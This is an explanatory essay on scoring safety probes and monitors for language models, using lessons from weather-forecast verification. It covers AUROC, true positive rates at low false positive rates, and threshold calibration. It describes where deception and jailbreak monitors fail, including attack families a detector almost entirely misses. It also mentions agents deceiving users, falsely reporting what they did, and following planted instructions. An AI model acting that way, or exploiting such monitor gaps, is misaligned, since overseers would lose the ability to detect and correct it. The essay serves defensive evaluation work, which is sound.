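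The spread of a probe's output is just as hard to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed an agent moving through a grid it could see completely, so the correct belief always gave its actual position a probability of 1. After the agent reasoned about its next move, the average entropy of the decoded belief rose from 1.494 to 2.085, and the accuracy of the probe's top guess about position fell from 34.8% to 13.1% on states that weren't in its training data. A state combines the agent's position with whether it has a key and whether a door is open. Okcu and colleagues say only that the decoded location became less precise. The agent may have become less sure where it was, but it's at least as likely that its position became harder for the probe to read.

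### Safety probes rarely have such targets

Few published safety probes have been scored by KL against a target distribution. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) trains its probes for harmful content on one yes-or-no label per exchange, and the safety monitoring probes in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also predict a binary label. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* uses KL in training but reports its results as false positive rates and recall (also called TPR).

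A probability distribution is more useful when a probe has to predict behaviour before the model responds. If a model would deceive the user in 3 of 50 responses to the same prompt, a single sampled response will usually be honest, and its label won't reflect the risk. The observed rate of 6% is a better target. KL divergence from that rate would penalise a probe that output 0.1% much more than one that output 12%, although both outputs are about 6 percentage points off. An alarm that reads finished transcripts can be scored against labels instead, because each transcript either contains the harmful behaviour or doesn't, and a proper score on those labels already rewards accurate probabilities.

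## What did weather forecasters learn about scoring rare events?

Deception and sabotage are probably rare in ordinary use, and many scores are misleading when nearly every case is negative. Weather forecasters have argued about this problem since 1884, when a US Army sergeant published tornado forecasts that looked almost perfect.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884, John Finley of the Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether each of 18 districts would have a tornado. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

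| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley reported that 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%, were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. But Finley had some skill. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 28 came true, while about two of 100 random tornado forecasts would have.

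Gilbert proposed leaving out the correct negatives:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) = 28/123 = 0.23

A forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores 0 on this measure. Meteorologists later reinvented it twice, as the "threat score" and the "critical success index". Gilbert saw that it still favours forecasters of common events, because random guesses hit those more often. A second version therefore subtracts the hits expected by chance from the top and bottom of the fraction, which lowers Finley's score to 0.22.

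The philosopher C. S. Peirce took a different approach. Suppose an infallible forecaster makes a fraction i of the forecasts, and someone who says "tornado" at random with probability r makes the rest. Then

TPR = i + (1 − i)r

FPR = (1 − i)r

Subtracting the second line from the first gives i = TPR − FPR. Finley's TPR was 54.9% and his FPR was 2.6%, so his Peirce score i is 0.52. For yes-or-no forecasts, AUROC equals (1 + i)/2, which is 0.76 here.

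Adding easy negatives raises Peirce's score but leaves Gilbert's ratio unchanged. If Finley had also correctly forecast "no tornado" 27,000 times in winter, accuracy would have risen to 99.7% and Peirce's score to 0.55, while Gilbert's ratio would still be 0.23. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, points out that Peirce's score approaches the TPR when events are rare. The score can therefore be high even when a large majority of alarms are false.

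Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, nevertheless argue that the Peirce skill score is the only one in the literature suited to rare and severe events. One of their reasons is that it penalises misses more than false alarms. They compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. The first has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the second has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. The Peirce score is 0.82 for the first and 0.50 for the second, while many other scores are the same for both.

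The extra penalty for misses is reasonable, but its size depends on the base rate, not the harm done. In Finley's data, a miss lowers Peirce's score by 1/51 and a false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so a miss counts 54 times as much. If tornadoes were half as common, a miss would count about 109 times as much, although a missed tornado would do the same damage. A safety team that knows roughly how bad a miss is would do better to use its own weights.

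### Skill scores

Gilbert's correction for chance was an early skill score. When lower scores are better, the general form is

skill = (reference score − forecast's score) / (reference score − perfect score)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as good as the reference has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. Skill depends heavily on the reference. Finley's accuracy has a skill of 0.36 relative to random forecasts with the same number of warnings, but −0.86 relative to never forecasting a tornado.

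For probabilities, the usual reference is a constant forecast of the base rate. A raw Brier score looks excellent for rare events because this constant already scores close to 0. Its Brier score is π(1 − π), where π is the base rate:

| Base rate | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 |

At the 1% base rate used for the invented probes earlier, B's score of 0.0325 gives a skill of −2.3, and C's score of 0.0080 gives a skill of 0.19.

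Treating Finley's forecasts as probabilities of 1 and 0 gives a Brier score of 0.034. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.018, so Finley's skill relative to it is −0.90. But tornadoes followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and 0.85% of the others, and replacing 1 and 0 with these frequencies raises the skill to 0.14. In 1885, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure that also gives 0.14. It is the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which for yes-or-no forecasts always equals the Brier skill after this recalibration.

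A skill score requires a base rate. H. H. Clayton, another participant in the debate, wanted to use the historical rate instead of the test-period rate. Murphy agrees that using the test-period rate understates skill, because forecasters get no credit for recognising that a period is unusual. For a monitor, the historical rate would be the rate in earlier traffic, if someone has measured it.

Skill scores make it easier to compare results across test sets with different base rates, but they aren't needed to rank probes on a single test set, because every probe has the same reference. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) gives similar advice about the scaled Brier score, another name for Brier skill.

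### Hedging

A forecaster hedges by stating something other than what they believe in order to get a better score. Proper scores remove this incentive. Nobody seems to have raised the problem of hedging in the Finley debate, according to Murphy, but Brier discussed it in 1950.

Even so, seismologists have used an improper score, the parimutuel gambling score, to rank earthquake forecasts. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. Each forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the average probability all the forecasters gave it, minus 1. Higher scores are better.

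If the true chance of an earthquake is 0.001 and the only competitor states 0.004, a forecaster's expected score is 0.00090 for stating the true 0.001 and 0.00100 for stating 0. A forecaster can therefore gain by understating the risk when a competitor overstates it. With two forecasters, the one closer to the truth still gets the higher expected score, but this is not guaranteed with three or more. It is also not guaranteed when seismologists score several forecasts separately against one reference and then compare the results.

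If researchers used the gambling score to compare each probe with a baseline that overstates the risk, they could choose a probe that always outputs 0 over one that outputs the true probabilities.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The scientists were charged with failing to warn the public, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only after disasters favours those who always predict a calamity.

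Their simulation draws 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Part of each outcome is predictable, and three forecasters state a probability distribution for it. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and uses it correctly. The unconditional forecaster always states the overall bell curve. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Lower scores are better:

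| Forecaster | Log score, all cases | Log score, top 5% of outcomes | Weighted log score, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist scored by far the worst overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. This advantage depended on how predictable the outcomes were. When the forecasters knew nearly everything about the next outcome, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too.

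The same thing happened with real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could change over time had a better log score than a simpler model across all quarters (0.83 against 1.04, where lower is better), but a worse score in the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth (2.02 against 1.63). Lerch and colleagues also cite Denrell and Fang, who found that economists who predicted extreme outcomes well tended to do worse overall.

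The reason is easy to derive for a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose an evaluator multiplies a proper score by w₁ when the event happens and by w₀ when it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the best probability to state is no longer p but

w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p))

Looking only at cases where the event happened means setting w₀ to 0. The best statement is then 1, however small p is.

Researchers can create the same problem by testing a probe mainly on transcripts they know to be deceptive. Probe A outputs 0.01 for everything, while B and C pick out the same 50 of 1,000 transcripts but give them 0.9 and 0.2. These are their Brier scores if the test set contains different mixtures of the same kinds of transcript:

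| Probe | All deceptive | Half deceptive | 1% deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.980 | 0.490 | 0.0099 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.0325 |
| C | 0.640 | 0.321 | 0.0080 |

B is the best probe on the first two test sets and the worst on the third. In the half-deceptive set, 96% of the transcripts that B and C pick out are deceptive, so B's probability of 0.9 is nearly right and C's 0.2 is far too low. When only 1% of all transcripts are deceptive, 20% of the ones they pick out are. A Brier score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a probe's probabilities will be in use.

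If the test set contains both classes, researchers can correct for this by weighting the transcripts to match the expected base rate. For an expected rate of 1%, each honest transcript in a balanced set would count 99 times as much as each deceptive one, which gives the scores in the last column. TPR, FPR and AUROC don't need this correction. But if the test set has only deceptive transcripts, researchers can measure only TPR, and a probe that flags everything would score 100%.

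*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that sorting all the cases by outcome and judging each group separately also biases the evaluation. Grouping cases by the stated probability is safe, and reliability diagrams do this.

### Weighting a score properly

An evaluator who cares most about extreme events can still emphasise them with a proper score, but has to fix the weighting rule in advance and keep scoring forecasts when no extreme event happens.

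The weighted log score in the simulation does this with a threshold at the top 5% of outcomes. When an outcome is above the threshold, a forecast gets its ordinary log score. When an outcome is below it, the score depends only on the total probability the forecast gave to outcomes below the threshold. The extremist gave those outcomes too little probability and so scores worse in most of the other 95% of cases, which again gives the perfect forecaster the better overall score.

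For a yes-or-no label, this weighted score is ordinary log loss, because the label has no degrees of severity. A developer can instead put more weight on the relevant range of costs, as Flores and colleagues do with their bounded Brier score. If a probe predicts a severity rating from 1 to 10, a developer can also calculate a separate Brier score for "at least 2", "at least 3" and so on, and give the higher ratings more weight in the total. Lerch and colleagues describe a continuous version of this method.

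Weighting doesn't make up for a lack of extreme cases. In most of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, weighted scores were no better than unweighted ones at identifying the better forecast. If a test set contains no outcomes above the threshold, the forecaster who gave them the lowest probability gets the best weighted score. Likewise, if a test set contains no severe sabotage, a score weighted towards it would be best for the probe that gave it the lowest probability.

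### The dispute over the Brier score

Forecasters also disagree about which proper score to use for rare events. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson argues that meteorologists should abandon the Brier score. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and one forecaster always states 0 while another always states 25%. The first gets the better Brier score because 0 is closer to 10% than 25% is. Jewson calls the forecast of 0 "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens one time in ten. Log loss gives it an infinite penalty.

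Serafini and colleagues generalise the example. If the true probability p is below one half, a forecast of 0 gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast above 2p. The estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before it struck was roughly 1 in 1,000. If that was the true chance, a forecast of "impossible" would score better on average than a forecast of "1 in 400". They suggest log loss for alarm systems in which overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

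Other papers make similar arguments for log loss. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) uses a log-based skill score partly because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that when two forecasts are equally far from the true probability in opposite directions, log loss gives a better score to the less certain one, which for a rare event is the one that overstates the risk.

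Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, makes a more theoretical case, deriving the log score from three requirements: scores must add up across forecasts, depend only on the probability given to what happened, and be strictly proper. Like McCutcheon's similar result, this derivation doesn't rule out the Brier score for a probe with only two classes.

The main argument for the Brier score is that a few cases can't dominate it. In the simulations in *Pitfalls and potentials*, log scores varied much more for methods that made extreme predictions, although the two scores mostly led to the same conclusions. The usual way to prevent infinite log losses can also go wrong. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, considers a log score that treats the probability of the actual outcome as at least 0.001. This score isn't proper, because stating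 0 is the best strategy whenever the true chance is below about 0.27%. Stating 0 gets the same score as stating 0.001 if the event happens, and a perfect score if it doesn't. Clipping the probe's output before calculating the probability of either outcome avoids this problem. The Brier score needs no clipping, and *AlphaBet* uses it as the training reward.

Jewson says that the argument against the Brier score doesn't depend on users' preferences, but under the cost model it seems to. Let c be the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. A forecast of 0 harms users with c below 0.1, who should act but don't. A forecast of 25% harms users with c between 0.1 and 0.25, who act when they shouldn't. The Brier score weights all values of c equally, so the second group counts for more. A team monitoring for catastrophic behaviour belongs in the first group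 and has good reason to share Jewson's intuition.

Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared many strictly proper rules on forecasts of world events and found that conclusions varied greatly between rules. But when events are very rare, any score provides little information because there are so few positive cases. Serafini and colleagues compared a forecast of 0.001 with one a third as large over 10,000 cases. Confidence intervals for the Brier and log scores favoured the higher forecast only if more than 12 events occurred, which would happen only about a fifth of the time if 0.001 were the true probability.

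### Quality and value

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways in which a forecast can be good. Consistency is how well the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is how well forecasts match what happens. Value is the benefit people gain by using forecasts to make decisions. Only quality and value apply to a probe. Scores such as the Brier score and AUROC measure quality. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes Murphy's view that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value by influencing users' decisions.

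The value of Finley's forecasts depends on the user. Taking shelter only when they predict a tornado is better than never taking shelter if c is below 28%, the share of tornado forecasts that came true, and better than taking shelter every day if c is above 0.85%, the share of "no tornado" forecasts that were wrong. The forecasts therefore help anyone who considers a miss between about 2.6 and 117 times as bad as a false alarm. They have no value for someone who considers the two errors equally bad, which is how accuracy counts them.

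Value also depends on what people would do without the forecast. In 1890, Nichols argued that the US weather service's forecasts should be compared with the decisions people would make from experience and ordinary signs of the weather. For a probe, the equivalent comparison is with the monitoring a team already has. Even a high-quality probe adds little value if a text classifier would catch the same transcripts just as quickly and cheaply.

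## Does a high AUROC mean that an alarm will work?

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. Out of a million transcripts, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

A better TPR would hardly help, because even perfect detection raises this share only to 0.99%. A lower FPR helps much more:

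| FPR | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 48.7% |

Finley's tornado forecasts had a lower TPR and a higher FPR than this probe, yet 28% of his tornado warnings were correct, because about one in 55 of all his forecasts was for a district that had a tornado.

Whether 0.94% is too low depends on the consequences of an alarm. The reviewer with c = 0.01 reads any transcript with at least a 1% chance of being deceptive, so these alarms fall just below the threshold. Reading all of the flagged transcripts would take about 840 hours at five minutes each. A system that halted a task at every alarm would stop 105 honest tasks for each deceptive one.

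### What an AUROC guarantees

AUROC averages the TPR over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% has only a hundredth of the weight. A probe that detected nothing up to an FPR of 1% and everything above it would have an AUROC of 0.99. Only an AUROC above 0.99 therefore guarantees any detection at an FPR of 1%.

The general limit follows from the shape of the ROC curve. If the TPR is t when the FPR is x, the curve is no higher than t anywhere to the left of x. The area above the curve is then at least x(1 − t), and this area is 1 − AUROC. Rearranging gives

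TPR at x ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / x

An AUROC of 0.995 guarantees a TPR of at least 50% at an FPR of 1%, but at an FPR of 0.5% the TPR could be zero. Most probes do better than these worst cases.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most false claims when its false positive rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps, and used a language model to judge whether each agent's report matched what it had done. They then ran the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted linear probes to its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 transcripts that contained false claims and 295 that didn't. With its threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 18.9% of the transcripts with false claims. At 2% it detected 56.8%, and at 5% it detected all of them.

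### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

Privacy researchers had the same problem with average scores and changed what they report. They study membership inference attacks, which are attempts to work out whether a record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first gives reliable information about anybody.

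Carlini and colleagues also tested a real attack, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model fits it well. Its accuracy on balanced data was 60%, yet it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was zero. They recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting ROC curves on logarithmic scales, which enlarge the low end. They preferred this to reporting the share of alarms that are real, because the base rate is often unknown.

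Their recommendation has become a convention in that field. *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, uses TPR at low FPR as a main measure and treats AUROC as supplementary. The forum post *PSA* proposed the same change for AI safety in response to Anthropic's defection probes. When AUROCs are already around 97% to 99%, a better method has little room to show an improvement. The post recommends reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

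Privacy attacks and safety alarms need low false positive rates for different reasons. A privacy attack does harm if it exposes a few people with certainty, even if it misses everyone else. A safety alarm needs a low false positive rate because honest transcripts vastly outnumber deceptive ones. It also needs a high true positive rate, because an alarm that caught one deceptive transcript in a thousand would be nearly useless even if every alert were correct.

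### One deception probe, three detection rates

Small differences in how researchers set the threshold can greatly change the TPR at a fixed FPR. A well-known deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) had a reported TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying what looks like an error in the released code.

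The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold for a 1% FPR should be the score that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless responses and used the score that 1% of them exceed. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the TPR on a set of role-playing transcripts fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must have been too low, giving a true FPR above 1%. One possible reason is that short responses have the most extreme averages but contribute few tokens to the pool.

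In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a reproduction of the method had an AUROC of 0.963 on the role-playing data and a TPR of 86.7% at an FPR of 1%. The published method therefore has three reported detection rates on the same kind of test, about 73%, 87% and 96%. AUROC can't reveal the error in the code, because it doesn't use a threshold. As Cooney and colleagues note, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that the choice of threshold is unstable and that even using another layer can change the detection rate considerably.

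The FPR also depends on which harmless cases researchers use. In the second reproduction, the threshold came from 1,000 responses to ordinary instructions. Honest answers in a role-play resemble deceptive ones much more closely than these responses do, so the probe could flag far more than 1% of the honest answers.

### Probes that developers have built for monitoring

McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes conversations had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across their test sets, but the best probe detected only 43% of these conversations at an FPR of 1%. The best language-model classifier detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the classifiers could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using the probes as a first filter with an FPR of 20% to 40%, followed by a check that uses more compute.

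Google DeepMind used the results of a similar study when it deployed probes against misuse of its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes by a weighted error rate at a fixed threshold and reported errors separately for each kind of traffic. The table compares a simple linear probe, the more complex probe they selected, and a language model that reads the text:

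| Kind of prompt | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Misses** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
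| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The linear probe averages over all tokens, so a harmful request has little effect on its score when hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens surround it. The selected probe largely solves this problem by taking its score from the highest average over any short stretch of text. Its false positive rate still varies from 0.7% to 11.5% at a single threshold, so the rate in use depends on how many users ask about security.

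Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by giving the FPR on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as the miss rate. These weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare, so a single miss still counts as much worse than a single false alarm. In the cost model, the weight on the FPR is c(1 − π) and the weight on the miss rate is (1 − c)π, where π is the base rate. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a ratio of ten means that a miss counts as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At that base rate, 1.3% of the selected probe's alarms would be for actual attacks, based on its results for short attacks and short coding requests.

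The developer Reflection AI has built a probe for the same purpose. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult validation set. On test data of the same kind, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against the model. The share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, although the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe.

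On a separate set of single requests, this probe had a higher AUROC than three language-model classifiers, but the ranking changed when only low false positive rates were counted. Partial AUROC covers the part of the curve where the false positive rate is below 10%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns use each monitor's stricter threshold, which allowed false alarms on at most about 1% of validation sessions.

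| Monitor | AUROC | Partial AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.962 | 0.867 | 67.6% | 2.00% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 | 62.2% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 | 52.7% | 0.13% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 57.6% | 0.13% |

The probe detected more harmful requests but raised many more false alarms. The differences in AUROC are small compared with their standard errors of 0.004 to 0.005. The lowest FPRs are also imprecise, because 0.13% is one request out of 750.

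### Thresholds that don't transfer

Reflection AI's probe raised fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than on its validation data because the validation data was harder. A threshold set on easy data raises more false alarms in use than it did in validation. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They ran each detector on four language models and twelve families of published attacks.

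They set each threshold to give an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from a curated set of instructions, then measured the FPR on prompts from real users. For MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with stored examples, the FPR was 12% to 27%, depending on the language model. For a linear probe, it was 12% to 20%. The FPR rose above 5% partly because both detectors had used prompts from the same curated set as examples of harmless text, so prompts from that set got unusually low scores.

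Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead brought the FPR close to 5%, but it also lowered detection. These are the linear probe's results, averaged over the twelve attack families:

| Language model | AUROC | TPR, curated threshold | TPR at 5% FPR on real users | TPR at 1% FPR on real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
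| Mistral | 0.881 | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

With the curated threshold, the probe appeared to detect 95% of attacks on Llama-2 at an FPR of 5%, but its FPR on real users was about 20%. At a true FPR of 1%, none of the four detectors had a mean TPR above 41.6% on any model. The probe's training data did not include the attack families in the test, so a developer who trained on known attacks might do better.

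Averages also hide attack families that a detector misses almost completely. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family but detected only one of its 500 prompts at a threshold set for a 5% FPR. The prompts scored higher than most harmless ones, but almost all fell just below the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK's TPR for the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR increased from 5.4% to 7.6%. The prompts in this family are very similar, which probably helps explain why their scores were so close. But the TPR on Llama-3 was also only 0.7% for a more varied set of 850 requests.

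Tehabsim and colleagues fixed this gap by replacing a quarter of MTK's stored harmful examples with ones that resembled the missed family. On Llama-3, the TPR for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who fixes one gap therefore has to retest all the other families.

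### Several readings per task

An agent may work through dozens of steps on one task, and a monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose each reading of an honest task has a 5% chance of triggering one. The chance that ten independent readings all stay quiet is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so 40.1% of honest tasks trigger at least one alarm. For n readings with an FPR of p, the share is

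1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 readings it is 64.2%. To keep the share at 5% over ten readings, the FPR per reading would have to be 0.51%.

Readings of the same task usually aren't independent. Gao points out that without assuming independence, if each of n readings has a false alarm rate of p, the share of honest tasks with at least one false alarm can be anything from p to np. With ten readings and a 5% rate, that share would be 5% if the false alarms always occurred together, and 50% if no task ever had more than one. Only a test on whole tasks can show where a monitor falls in this range. Repeated readings also give a monitor more chances to detect a deceptive task, but if the deception is visible in only one step, the other readings mostly add false alarms.

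Zhang and colleagues mix the two units, reporting TPR per transcript and FPR per turn. The agents took 16 turns on average, so if the readings were independent, an FPR of 1% per turn would mean a false alarm in 15% of honest transcripts. The true share was probably much lower. If the AUROC of 0.979 refers to whole transcripts, the limit derived earlier means that at most 0.021 / (1 − 0.189), or 2.6%, of honest transcripts could have scored above the threshold with that FPR. At the threshold that caught every false claim, the formula gives no limit, so the share of honest transcripts flagged there is unknown.

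Alfano and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their thresholds for whole sessions, since a single false alarm can interrupt one.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A team that wants to promise a false positive rate of at most 5% needs enough harmless cases to set the threshold. The most cautious threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless cases, with an alarm only for scores above it. This threshold fails if more than 5% of all harmless cases would score above it.

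For that to happen, all m cases must have come from the lower-scoring 95%. The chance of this is at most 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident in the threshold, the team needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

So it needs 59 cases. The same calculation gives larger numbers for stricter limits:

| Highest FPR allowed | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
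| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, the false positive rate has to be near 0.01% for about half the alarms to be real. Certifying that rate takes about 30,000 independent harmless cases, so 30,000 steps from 100 tasks wouldn't be enough. The cases also have to come from the same kind of traffic that the monitor will be used on.

These are minimum numbers, and a team with only that many cases will usually miss more positive cases than necessary. If the threshold is the highest of 59 scores, the expected FPR is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, which is below the 5% limit. With more cases, the team can choose a lower threshold and still be confident of staying within the limit.

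### Gao's four tests

Gao applied this method to four tasks. The first was to recognise high-stakes inputs, using data from McKenzie and colleagues. The other three were to predict whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would follow instructions an attacker had planted in its data, and whether an agent would fail a task on a business website. The first two rows below are for monitors that combine activations with text, and the others are for monitors that use activations alone.

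| Task | AUROC | TPR and FPR, 5% limit | TPR and FPR, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 64.2%, 0.7% | 74.2%, 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9%, 2.4% | 78.2%, 9.1% |
| Planted instructions, last token | 0.803 | 5.3%, 0% | 52.6%, 18.7% |
| Planted instructions, token average | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 10.5%, 0% |
| Website tasks | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The monitors fell short for different reasons. For high-stakes inputs, Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold, so meeting the 5% FPR limit required setting it at the highest of their scores. The resulting FPR was well below the limit, and with a larger set the monitor might have detected more high-stakes inputs. For refusals, there were 372 such cases, enough to use the twelfth-highest score. Even a threshold without a safety margin detected only 74.8% of refusals, so the main problem was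 that many refusals and non-refusals had similar scores.

In the test with planted instructions, the agent attempted each case ten times. The monitor that averaged over tokens had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt followed the attacker's instructions. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts whole cases. The test fell short of its planned minimum of 40 positive cases, but a monitor with a true TPR of 8% would miss all 38 only about 4% of the time, so two more cases would hardly have changed the conclusion.

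Gao set the last-token monitor's threshold for an FPR of at most 10%, but the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. A result this bad would have had a probability of about 0.2% if the calibration cases had been like the test cases. The two sets probably differed, and using more calibration cases would not fix that.

For the website tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for even a 10% limit on the false positive rate (FPR), so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao doesn't count the resulting FPR of zero as a success.

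Training a monitor for the range of FPRs at which it will be used can help, even if it lowers full AUROC. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to maximise partial AUROC below an FPR of 10%. Full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the TPR at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. With a version for the 5% limit, the TPR fell from 71.9% to 57.4%, so the method isn't reliable yet.

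### When AUROC and activations are useful

AUROC is still a reasonable way to compare probes early in development. It requires no threshold, and it uses the data more fully than TPR at a low FPR. For example, Zhang and colleagues had 295 negative transcripts, so an FPR of 1% per transcript would depend on about three of them, while AUROC uses all 10,915 pairs of a positive and a negative transcript.

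AUROC also helps explain why an alarm fails. On Llama-3, the linear probe and MTK both missed nearly all of the attack family described above. The linear probe's AUROC for that family was 0.586, so it could hardly distinguish those attacks from harmless prompts, and no threshold would make it a good detector. MTK's AUROC was 0.918, so it usually ranked the attacks above harmless prompts, but their scores were too low to pass a strict threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend keeping AUROC as a measure of ranking, alongside the TPR for each attack family and the FPR on realistic traffic.

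Some researchers replace AUROC with AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are real against the TPR. That share depends on the base rate, so AUPRC does too. An AUPRC from a balanced test set would therefore greatly overstate how well an alarm works for rare behaviour. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) reports many improper uses of AUPRC in place of AUROC, found by searching more than 1.5 million papers with help from a language model.

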